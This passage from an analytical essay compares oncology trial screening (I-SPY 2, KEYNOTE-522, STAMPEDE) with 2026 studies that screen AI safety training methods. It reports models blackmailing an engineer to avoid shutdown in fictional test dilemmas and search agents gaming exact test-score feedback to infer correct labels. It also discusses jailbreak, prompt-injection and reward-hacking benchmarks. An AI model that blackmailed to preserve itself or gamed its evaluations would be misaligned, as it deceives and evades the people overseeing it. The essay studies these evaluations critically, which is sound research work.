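The researchers planned a phase 3 trial of neratinib, but standard treatment changed first. Doctors had begun to combine trastuzumab with another HER2 drug, pertuzumab, so the researchers now planned to test neratinib together with one or both of those drugs. Neratinib had graduated on the claim that it works better than trastuzumab, but that comparison no longer mattered much to patients.

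The FDA approved neratinib after a phase 3 trial called ExteNET, in which patients took neratinib or a placebo for a year after finishing treatment with trastuzumab. ExteNET showed that the drug is useful, but it didn't test the result from I-SPY 2.

#### Veliparib with carboplatin

Carboplatin damages the DNA of cancer cells, and veliparib blocks an enzyme that repairs DNA. The pair graduated for triple-negative tumours, which have neither hormone receptors nor HER2. The estimated response rates, based on just 39 treated patients and 21 controls, were 51% with the pair and 26% without it. Rugo and colleagues say their design could not separate the effects of the two drugs.

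The phase 3 trial BrighTNess compared adding veliparib plus carboplatin with adding carboplatin alone. *Addition of the PARP inhibitor veliparib plus carboplatin or carboplatin alone* (2018) reported the first results. *Long-term efficacy and safety of addition of carboplatin with or without veliparib* (Geyer, Sikov and colleagues, 2022) followed the patients for a median of 4.5 years. Event-free survival means living without the cancer progressing or returning, and without a new cancer.

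| Added to standard chemotherapy | Patients | Complete response | Event-free survival at four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carboplatin and veliparib | 316 | 53% | 78% |
| Carboplatin | 160 | 58% | 79% |
| Neither | 158 | 31% | 69% |

Veliparib and carboplatin together raised the response rate by 22 points, close to the 25 points in I-SPY 2. But all of that gain seems to have come from carboplatin. Veliparib's own contribution was −4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −14 to 5, so the trial rules out all but a small benefit from veliparib.

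Whether this was a false graduation depends on the claim. The combination of veliparib and carboplatin does what I-SPY 2 predicted, but veliparib, the new drug whose maker sponsored the arm, adds nothing to carboplatin's effect. Even before BrighTNess reported, there was evidence that carboplatin might explain the benefit. Rugo and colleagues cite two earlier trials in which carboplatin, without veliparib, had raised response rates by 16 and 13 percentage points.

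*Expanding the Use of PARP Inhibitors as Monotherapy and in Combination* defends veliparib by arguing that BrighTNess used a low dose and that an intermittent schedule might work better. That may be so, but I-SPY 2 had used the same dose, 50 mg twice a day. A different schedule would be a new candidate and would have to start the testing process again.

#### Pembrolizumab

Pembrolizumab helps the immune system attack cancer. I-SPY 2 gave it to 69 patients, and it graduated in all three signatures tested. In triple-negative cancer, the estimated response rate was 60%, against 22% for controls. In cancers with hormone receptors but no HER2, the rates were 30% and 13%.

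The phase 3 trial KEYNOTE-522 tested pembrolizumab in 1,174 patients with triple-negative breast cancer. The response rates, calculated from counts in Oncology Nursing News (2024), were 63% with pembrolizumab and 56% with placebo. The gain was about 8 points, a fifth of the gain in I-SPY 2.

Carboplatin probably explains most of the difference. Both groups in KEYNOTE-522 received it, but the I-SPY 2 controls did not. The response rate on placebo was 56%, close to the 58% that BrighTNess found for carboplatin alone, so pembrolizumab had less room to improve it. Patients in KEYNOTE-522 also took pembrolizumab for longer before surgery than those in I-SPY 2, and continued it afterwards.

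A 300-patient trial using the KEYNOTE-522 regimens would have had only about a 26% chance of showing a better response rate. The I-SPY 2 prediction assumed the old control, so this doesn't show that it was wrong, but the predicted chance of success stopped being relevant once the control improved.

KEYNOTE-522 still succeeded on the outcomes that matter most, overall and event-free survival. CancerNetwork's *Pembrolizumab Demonstrates Durable EFS and OS Benefit in High-Risk TNBC* (2026) reports that, in the final analysis, an estimated 85.1% of patients on pembrolizumab were alive after seven years, compared with 77.2% on placebo. Event-free survival was 78.3% with pembrolizumab and 69.8% with placebo.

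A second phase 3 trial, KEYNOTE-756, tested the drug in cancers with hormone receptors. Targeted Oncology reports response rates of 24.3% with the drug and 15.6% without it, a statistically significant gain of about 9 points, compared with 17 points in I-SPY 2. Carboplatin can't explain the smaller gain, because neither trial used it. The two trials selected high-risk patients differently, which may have contributed. Chance may also have contributed, since only 40 patients with this type of cancer took pembrolizumab in I-SPY 2, and the standard error of the gain in that trial was at least 7 points.

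| Graduate and type of cancer | Response in I-SPY 2 | Gain | Response in phase 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veliparib and carboplatin, triple-negative | 51% v 26% | 25 points | 53% v 31% | 22 points |
| Pembrolizumab, triple-negative | 60% v 22% | 38 points | 63% v 56% | 8 points |
| Pembrolizumab, hormone receptors but no HER2 | 30% v 13% | 17 points | 24% v 16% | 9 points |
| Neratinib, HER2 but no hormone receptors | 56% v 33% | 23 points | no matching trial | – |

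All three gains shrank in phase 3. Only in the first row were the treatments nearly the same in both trials, and that gain shrank slightly.

#### Graduates without a phase 3 test

*Recent advances in neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer* lists other graduates: MK-2206, which blocks a growth signal inside cells; the HER2 drugs T-DM1 and pertuzumab; and a combination of durvalumab and olaparib. Its account of the graduates gives phase 3 results only for veliparib with carboplatin and for pembrolizumab in triple-negative cancer.

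I-SPY 2 did not require anyone to run a confirmatory trial, as Rugo and colleagues point out. The company decides whether to continue developing a graduate, and that decision also depends on side effects, costs, rival drugs and changes in standard care. An abandoned graduate may have been ineffective, or it may have worked but been a poor investment.

Counting approvals doesn't solve this problem. Neratinib is approved for a different use. Pertuzumab with trastuzumab already had accelerated approval when Park and colleagues published their results in 2016, so that approval can't be credited to the screen. With only nine graduates, counting one uncertain case as a false graduation raises the rate by 11 percentage points.

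### When the early outcome misleads

A complete response is a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about. The 85% rule was based on predicted success on this surrogate, not on predicted survival.

Complete response is worth measuring because patients whose tumours disappear do much better than the rest. In the placebo group of KEYNOTE-522, 94.4% of patients with a complete response were alive after five years, compared with 65.7% of those without one. Rugo and colleagues note that the link is particularly strong in triple-negative and HER2-positive cancers.

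But a link between response and survival in individual patients doesn't prove that a drug that raises the response rate will also extend survival. The patients who respond may have cancers that are easier to treat, and might have lived longer on any drug. A new drug could clear the visible tumour in more patients without stopping the cells that have already spread. To find out whether a gain in the surrogate leads to a gain in survival, researchers have to compare whole treatment groups.

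The trials that made this comparison had conflicting results. In BrighTNess, carboplatin raised the response rate and improved event-free survival, with a hazard ratio of 0.57 compared with receiving neither carboplatin nor veliparib. Veliparib improved neither outcome. Overall survival did not differ significantly between the groups, but with 16 deaths in the carboplatin group and 24 in the group that received neither drug, the death rate would have had to fall by half for the difference to be significant.

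Pembrolizumab has given mixed results. *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy in Hormone Receptor-Positive Breast Cancer* reports that the drug raised the response rate in I-SPY 2 patients with this type of cancer, but their event-free survival at three years was similar to that of the controls. The group was too small to settle whether the drug improves event-free survival. KEYNOTE-756 also found a better response rate, but it was still unclear whether this would lead to better event-free survival when ESMO Daily Reporter covered the trial in *Neoadjuvant pembrolizumab plus chemotherapy increases pathological complete response*.

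OncLive's *Pembrolizumab Plus Chemo Misses EFS End Point in Cisplatin-Eligible MIBC* (2026) reports the results of KEYNOTE-866, a bladder cancer trial that added pembrolizumab to chemotherapy before surgery. The complete response rate was higher with pembrolizumab, though the trial did not formally test this difference. But event-free survival was not significantly better, and overall survival was similar.

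The surrogate can also understate a benefit. If pembrolizumab in KEYNOTE-522 had only turned some non-responders into responders, and each group had then survived as it did on placebo, five-year survival would have risen from 81.7% to 83.8%. *Overall Survival with Pembrolizumab in Early-Stage Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* (Schmid, Cortes and colleagues, 2024) reports 86.6%. More than half of the gain therefore seems to have come about in some other way, perhaps from the doses after surgery. This calculation is rough, because responders on pembrolizumab may differ from responders on placebo. A drug that works mainly in that other way could fail a screen that measures only the response at surgery.

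The main reply to these objections is that survival takes too long to measure. I-SPY 2 recruited its pembrolizumab patients in one year and had their final response rates a few months later. KEYNOTE-522 enrolled its first patients in 2017 and reported a significant survival benefit in 2024. A screen that waited seven years for each drug would test very few. An imperfect surrogate can be good enough for choosing what to test next, as long as the confirmatory trial measures the final outcome.

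Early data can be a weak basis for approving a drug. In 2021 the FDA criticised Merck, the maker of pembrolizumab, for seeking approval in early triple-negative breast cancer on a premature outcome, according to Fierce Pharma's *With survival win, Merck's Keytruda redeems itself in early triple-negative breast cancer*. Later survival data supported the drug, but they don't show that the early data were sufficient, since the same drug raised the response rate in bladder cancer without a clear benefit.

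An attack success rate on 200 written prompts is a surrogate too, for the harm that a deployed model would do.

### Screening and confirming in one trial

In STAMPEDE, the four-stage prostate cancer trial described earlier, a treatment that passes the interim analyses stays in the same trial until the final survival analysis, which serves as confirmation. No company has to decide whether to pay for a second trial, so the treatments that pass all get a final result.

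The original arms of the STAMPEDE prostate cancer trial tested the chemotherapy drug docetaxel, the bone drug zoledronic acid and celecoxib, each alone, and zoledronic acid combined with each of the other two. The trial dropped both celecoxib arms and took the other three to the survival analysis. Docetaxel lengthened survival, both alone and with zoledronic acid, but zoledronic acid alone did not. Abiraterone, a hormone treatment added to the trial later, also lengthened survival.

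Zoledronic acid shows why the last stage matters. Its failure-free survival results were not poor enough for it to be dropped at the interim analyses, so it would have counted as a graduate if the trial had ended there.

This design is slow; the first survival results came about ten years after the trial opened. Researchers must also confirm each surviving treatment against a control that may become outdated, although STAMPEDE could change the standard care as it went along. A safety team has less need for a single continuous trial because it can confirm a recipe in days. It can copy the more important feature, a final test and a published result for every graduate, including those that nobody wants to adopt any more.

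### How far the record tests the 85% rule

I-SPY 2 graduated 9 of 23 treatments, or 39%. We can infer little from that rate alone about how many graduates were false, because very different assumptions fit it equally well. Suppose a drug that works had an 80% chance of graduating. If a useless drug had a 10% chance, about 42% of the drugs would have to work to produce nine graduates, and 15% of the graduates would be useless. If a useless drug had a 30% chance, only 18% of the drugs would have to work, and 63% of the graduates would be useless.

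The phase 3 results narrow this range only slightly. Pembrolizumab and the combination of veliparib with carboplatin each passed a phase 3 test of roughly the same claim on which they had graduated. Two successes out of two are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 16% to 100%. The two are also not a random sample, because companies tend to pay for phase 3 trials of the drugs they believe in most.

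We also can't tell from this record whether 85% was the right threshold. That would require phase 3 results for drugs on both sides of it, including some that were rejected in I-SPY 2, and companies have little reason to pay for trials of rejected drugs. No one ran the 300-patient trials whose results the rule was meant to predict, either. BrighTNess comes closest, with the same chemotherapy and outcome, but it was more than twice as large.

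The individual cases are more informative than the totals, because each reveals a problem that a stricter threshold would not have fixed. Given enough patients, veliparib plus carboplatin would have graduated even at a 95% threshold, because the combination works. A higher threshold would not have kept neratinib's comparison with trastuzumab relevant, or helped anyone predict that carboplatin would become part of the control for pembrolizumab. To prevent these problems, a team has to test the parts of a bundle separately and update the control before the confirmatory test.

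A safety team can also estimate how often its rule promotes useless candidates and how often it discards good ones, numbers that I-SPY 2 lacks. To do this, the team can retest all its graduates and a random sample of the candidates it rejected against both the original control and the current one.

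## How safety training methods have been screened so far

Three public studies from 2026 each tried many safety training methods and promoted a few. Wen and colleagues looked for ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Chen and colleagues looked for fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour. *ReSI*, an October paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory and four universities, looked for recipes that help a model resist attacks. AI agents ran much of the search in each study, and none of the studies set a limit on false graduations in advance.

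| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | *ReSI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Methods from nine agents, with unlimited scoring | 44 to 221 methods per failure | About ten short pilots per round, then two recipes in full |
| Screening data | The chat test set | Three to five safety benchmarks | 128 held-out requests |
| Graduation rule | Researchers picked leading methods | Best held-out score among the leaders | Largest gain above zero that passes the guardrails |
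| Guardrails | None | Three capability benchmarks | 50 harmless requests and 50 instruction prompts |
| Evidence after selection | Two other datasets, one production trial | Automated audits, larger models | Separate attack tests |

### A search scored on its own test set

The weak-to-strong problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model, the teacher, labels the training examples and makes many mistakes. The researcher has to train a larger model on those labels so that it does as well as it would with correct ones. Wen and colleagues score a method by the performance gap recovered:

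(method's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct labels would give 80% accuracy, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75, because it recovers three quarters of the gap. Dividing by the gap magnifies noise, so an error of 1 percentage point in the method's accuracy changes the score here by 0.05.

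The task in the main dataset was to judge which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude agents, each starting from a different research direction, recovered 0.97 of it within five days.

The agents received exact test scores after every submission, so 0.97 is the best of many scores on data that guided the search. Besides picking lucky seeds, agents could work out the correct labels for the examples they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

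Testing on different-looking data didn't expose every shortcut either. On a mathematics dataset, the agents found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so they could do well without using the teacher's labels. On a coding dataset, they ran the programs. Methods that exploited patterns in these two datasets also scored well on the harder problems meant to test generalisation. The researchers therefore searched only on the chat data and kept mathematics and coding for checking the results.

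They applied two methods to those datasets, changing only the methods' settings. The method with the highest chat score worked on both. The second worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker there. These transfers are the study's best evidence, since the agents had developed both methods on chat data. But one complete success in two attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 99%. The result also shows only that the top method can work on new data after retuning, not that it works unchanged.

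For the production trial, the researchers adapted a leading method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that asking the model to give its preferences as a single letter was too crude, and they had not tried richer ways. The trial is therefore better described as inconclusive than as a failure of the method.

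### Ten failures and a held-out benchmark

Chen and colleagues designed a more careful pipeline. For each failure, five agents shared a leaderboard and worked for up to 48 hours on a model with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. On each benchmark, the evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. It then took the geometric mean of these results, which is zero if the method fails to improve the score on any benchmark. With four independent benchmarks, a useless method would beat the untrained model on all of them only about 6% of the time.

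| Failure | Methods | Gap closed by the winner | What was new in the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Choices in text adventures |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | A setting with tools |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | An unseen type of attack |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | Two-person scenes, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | Another regulation, same benchmark |
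| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Other games, same benchmark |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | New dataset with repeated pressure |

The counts come from a chart by Chen and colleagues and add up to 1,660, slightly more than the 1,601 methods in their text.

The researchers acknowledge the winner's curse, and a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose there are four benchmarks with 200 examples each, the untrained model scores 50% on all of them, and 150 methods all have a true score of 70%. Each method then closes 40% of the gap, but the one with the highest measured score would appear to close about 49%. A bias of 9 points could account for a third of the result for sycophancy, but only a small part of the result for deception, where repeated searches closed 85% of the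 gap on average, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

The held-out tests support the overall claim well. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on held-out material that the agents had never seen. If none of the methods worked, that would happen about once in a thousand studies. But for power seeking and privacy, the held-out material came from a benchmark that the agents had also optimised, so the claim for those two is narrower.

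The researchers then applied the method they had chosen for each failure to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. This test reused the held-out benchmark they had used to choose the methods, so it covered new models but not new questions. The Petri audits did use new material, in conversations of up to five turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rating the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

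For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from further down the leaderboard, with 100 conversations each. Lower scores are safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the 50th percentile | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle-ranked methods did about as well in the audits as the top-ranked ones. Chen and colleagues say that four methods per failure are too few to show whether the benefit levels off. If it does, a team loses little by choosing any method from the top half, so it can pick the one that worsens the guardrail measures least.

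Another experiment suggests that leaderboard order predicts audit results poorly. The researchers repeated two searches but allowed only methods that an AI judge considered novel. On sycophancy, the new winner scored higher than the original winner on the benchmarks but did worse in the audits, where it was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the two winners had similar benchmark scores, but the novel one was much safer in the audits.

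The study also compares the agents with 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents also had about 150 chances to get a lucky score.

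In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the gap in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agents optimised the Petri score itself, the 65% is a screening result, and confirming it would take a different kind of test.

### What the capability filter lets through

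The agents' methods also had to pass a capability filter with 300 questions from MMLU, 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following. The filter rejected a method only if its 95% interval on any benchmark was entirely below the untrained model's. This rule is very lenient because two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about 2.8 standard errors of the difference. A harmless method therefore has only a 0.3% chance of rejection on each benchmark, but a method that causes a large loss of capability can still pass.

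Chen and colleagues estimate that the filter catches only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. If the limit is 12 points and the errors are independent, a method that truly loses 10 points passes about two thirds of the time, and one that loses 5 points passes about 95% of the time.

The methods that graduated lost some capability. Instruction following fell for all ten, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Those five involved four different base models, so luck is an unlikely explanation. GSM8K scores fell by 10 points for the reward-hacking method and 5 for the social-bias method, while MMLU scores mostly held steady. The researchers say the filter "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Anthropic says in its summary that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities", which the instruction-following results contradict.

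A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate to pass a guardrail also tends to choose one close to the guardrail's limit. Chen and colleagues saw this in two week-long searches on larger models, where agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. One guardrail compared each candidate's rate of needless refusals with the untrained model's. On a model with 72 billion parameters, all 12 rejected candidates that outscored the winner failed this guardrail, and the winner passed it by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the best candidate that passed scored 21.6 out of 100 for safety and barely met the limit, while the best rejected one scored 48.0.

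These two winners added very few refusals because the limits were tight. With a looser limit, the agents could have raised the safety score further by making the model refuse more. A team should therefore choose a limit assuming that its winner may reach it.

### An update accepted on 128 requests

*ReSI* improves a model in rounds, each with three steps:

1. Three automated attack methods search for prompts that make the current model give harmful answers.
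2. Short pilot runs combine each source of successful attacks with each of three training methods. The system ranks the results by the drop in attack success rate on 128 held-out requests and keeps at most two recipes, both with gains above zero.
3. The system trains these recipes in full. If one fails the final gate, the system can revise it up to three times in each phase of training. The passing model with the largest gain becomes the starting point for the next round.

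The gate requires a gain of any size on the 128 requests. The model's rates of complying with harmless requests and of following instructions can each be at most 3 points lower than the original model's, with 50 prompts for each measure. If fewer than 5% of the ordinary attacks succeed on the current model, the gate instead measures the gain on 50 prompts from H-CoT, a harder attack that manipulates a model's reasoning.

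The comparison with the original model stops small losses from adding up over the rounds. But the gate has no significance test, and its samples are very small. Suppose a recipe has no real effect, and its answers differ from the current model's on about 13 of the 128 requests, with each difference equally likely to be an improvement or a new failure. The improvements and new failures will exactly cancel about 11% of the time. The recipe will pass in half of the remaining cases, or about 44% of the time overall. Requiring a net improvement of at least five answers would lower this to roughly 10%. *ReSI* graded 2,000 requests from the same benchmark in its final evaluation, so it could probably have used more requests in the gate.

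The guardrails are no stricter. Suppose the original model complies with all 50 harmless requests, and a recipe lowers the true compliance rate to 96%. With a 3-point margin, the new model passes if it refuses at most one request, which happens about 40% of the time. If a team tried four versions with this same loss and independent results, at least one would pass 87% of the time. A non-inferiority test with the same margin would need about 530 harmless requests per model at a 96% compliance rate.

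One of the paper's examples shows that a choice can depend on just a few answers. In a round with Qwen, the pilots used three sources of attack data. Of 50 H-CoT attacks, 8 succeeded against the leading recipe's model and 15 against each of the other two. After full training, 13 succeeded against the leader. The winner's curse may explain part of that increase, although the training data and schedule had also changed. This model then failed the instruction-following guardrail, so the system continued its training with reinforcement learning. Two saved versions from that phase differed by two H-CoT attacks and one ordinary request, and the system kept the better one.

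Even so, the final models are much safer. X-Teaming, an attack in which AI systems adapt their approach over several turns, was not used in training or selection. It tests 159 harmful behaviours. The table also shows changes, in percentage points, on three capability benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | X-Teaming success before | After | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
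|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 80.5% | 17.0% | +3.0 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| Ministral | 100% | 27.7% | −5.1 | −3.3 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek | 98.7% | 37.7% | +1.0 | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| Safin | 64.8% | 43.4% | +1.5 | +2.3 | −1.8 |

On average, the success rate fell from 86% to 31%. Even the smallest drop, 21 points for Safin, is almost four standard errors. A weak gate does little harm when the true effects are this large. But the table compares only the original and final models, so it doesn't show whether every accepted round helped. Three of the four models went through more than one round, and a useless update could have passed in any of those rounds.

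Ministral's scores fell most on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, neither of which was part of the gate. The declines are 1.1 and 1.6 standard errors, so each could be due to chance. Two other safety-training methods lowered Ministral's scores on both benchmarks by similar amounts, which makes a real decline more likely. However, all three comparisons use the same scores for the original model, so if those scores were high by chance, every method would look harmful. Instruction following declined more consistently, falling slightly for all four models, as it did for all ten of the methods that Chen and colleagues selected.

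The search wasn't always better than a fixed method. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced one of the two rivals, an automated fine-tuning agent. The other, MAGIC, trains an attacker and a defender against each other. On Qwen, X-Teaming attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time against both MAGIC and the search, though MAGIC's model refused more harmless requests. On Ministral, the attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time against MAGIC and 95.6% against the fine-tuning agent, compared with 27.7% against the search.

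*ReSI* states that its results on the H-CoT prompts and some of the guardrail prompts are not independent evidence, because those prompts appear in both the gate and the final evaluation. It also states that comparing single training runs does not establish statistical significance.

Another concern is that GPT-4o judged the answers in both the gate and the final attack tests, so its mistakes affect both. It scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Under its instructions, a 4 means the answer contains explicitly prohibited content but does not fully do what the user wanted. A recipe that turned every 5 into a 4 would therefore appear to stop all attacks.

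### When the screen resembles the training

A candidate method can pass a screen because its training resembled the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic. The test puts a model in a fictional dilemma where misbehaving, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, would help it reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three dilemmas.

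| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two recipes look equally good on this test, but their results differed on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas similar to the test's did not reduce misbehaviour on the held-out audit measures, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on such dilemmas risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

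More questions of the same kind would not have prevented this false graduation, because the recipe really did improve behaviour in such dilemmas.

Selection alone can have the same effect, even if the candidates never train on anything like the test. When Chen and colleagues let a team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, which trained and scored 453 methods in total. Each team successfully optimised one benchmark, but the winners' average change on the other measures was close to zero. The main study's use of three to five benchmarks per failure was therefore important.

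Kutasov and colleagues also tested parts of a bundle separately, which the other studies mostly did not do. They left out individual steps of the process that produced the advice data. Misbehaviour was 2% without the step that rewrote the users' questions, about the same as with the full process, but 19% without the step that rewrote the AI's answers. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depended on rewriting the answers.

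The second check was whether safety gains survive further training. The researchers trained several versions of a smaller model on documents about how Claude should behave, then put them through reinforcement learning alongside a version that had not been trained on those documents. The gains persisted. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains from their methods persist, which a developer would need to know before adding one of those methods to a production model.

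### Error rates fixed in advance

No public pipeline for screening safety training methods seems to have fixed its error rates beforehand, although one could easily exist without being well known. The closest match is *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, which applies learn-then-test, a method with a preset error rate, to the settings of a finished model, such as its temperature, prompt or safety filter threshold.

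It leaves out training recipes because training large models repeatedly takes too much compute. That reason hardly applies to the small models in these searches, where a candidate needs about 30 minutes on one GPU. A greater difficulty is that a claim about a recipe needs several training runs with different seeds.

Even after agents have searched without restriction, a team can set the error rate of its final test. For the ten failures, the researchers could have announced a pass mark for the Petri audits before running them. With 100 audits per model, the intervals for deception imply a standard error of about 0.45 points for the difference between a method and the untrained model. To limit the chance of any false positive among the ten winners to 5%, each would have to improve by about 1.2 points. The winners for deception and prompt injection improved by 1.8 and 6.6 points, so both would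 have passed.

That calculation treats each trained model as fixed. Training every winner with five new seeds would take about 25 GPU-hours across all ten failures and would let the researchers make the same claim about the methods themselves.
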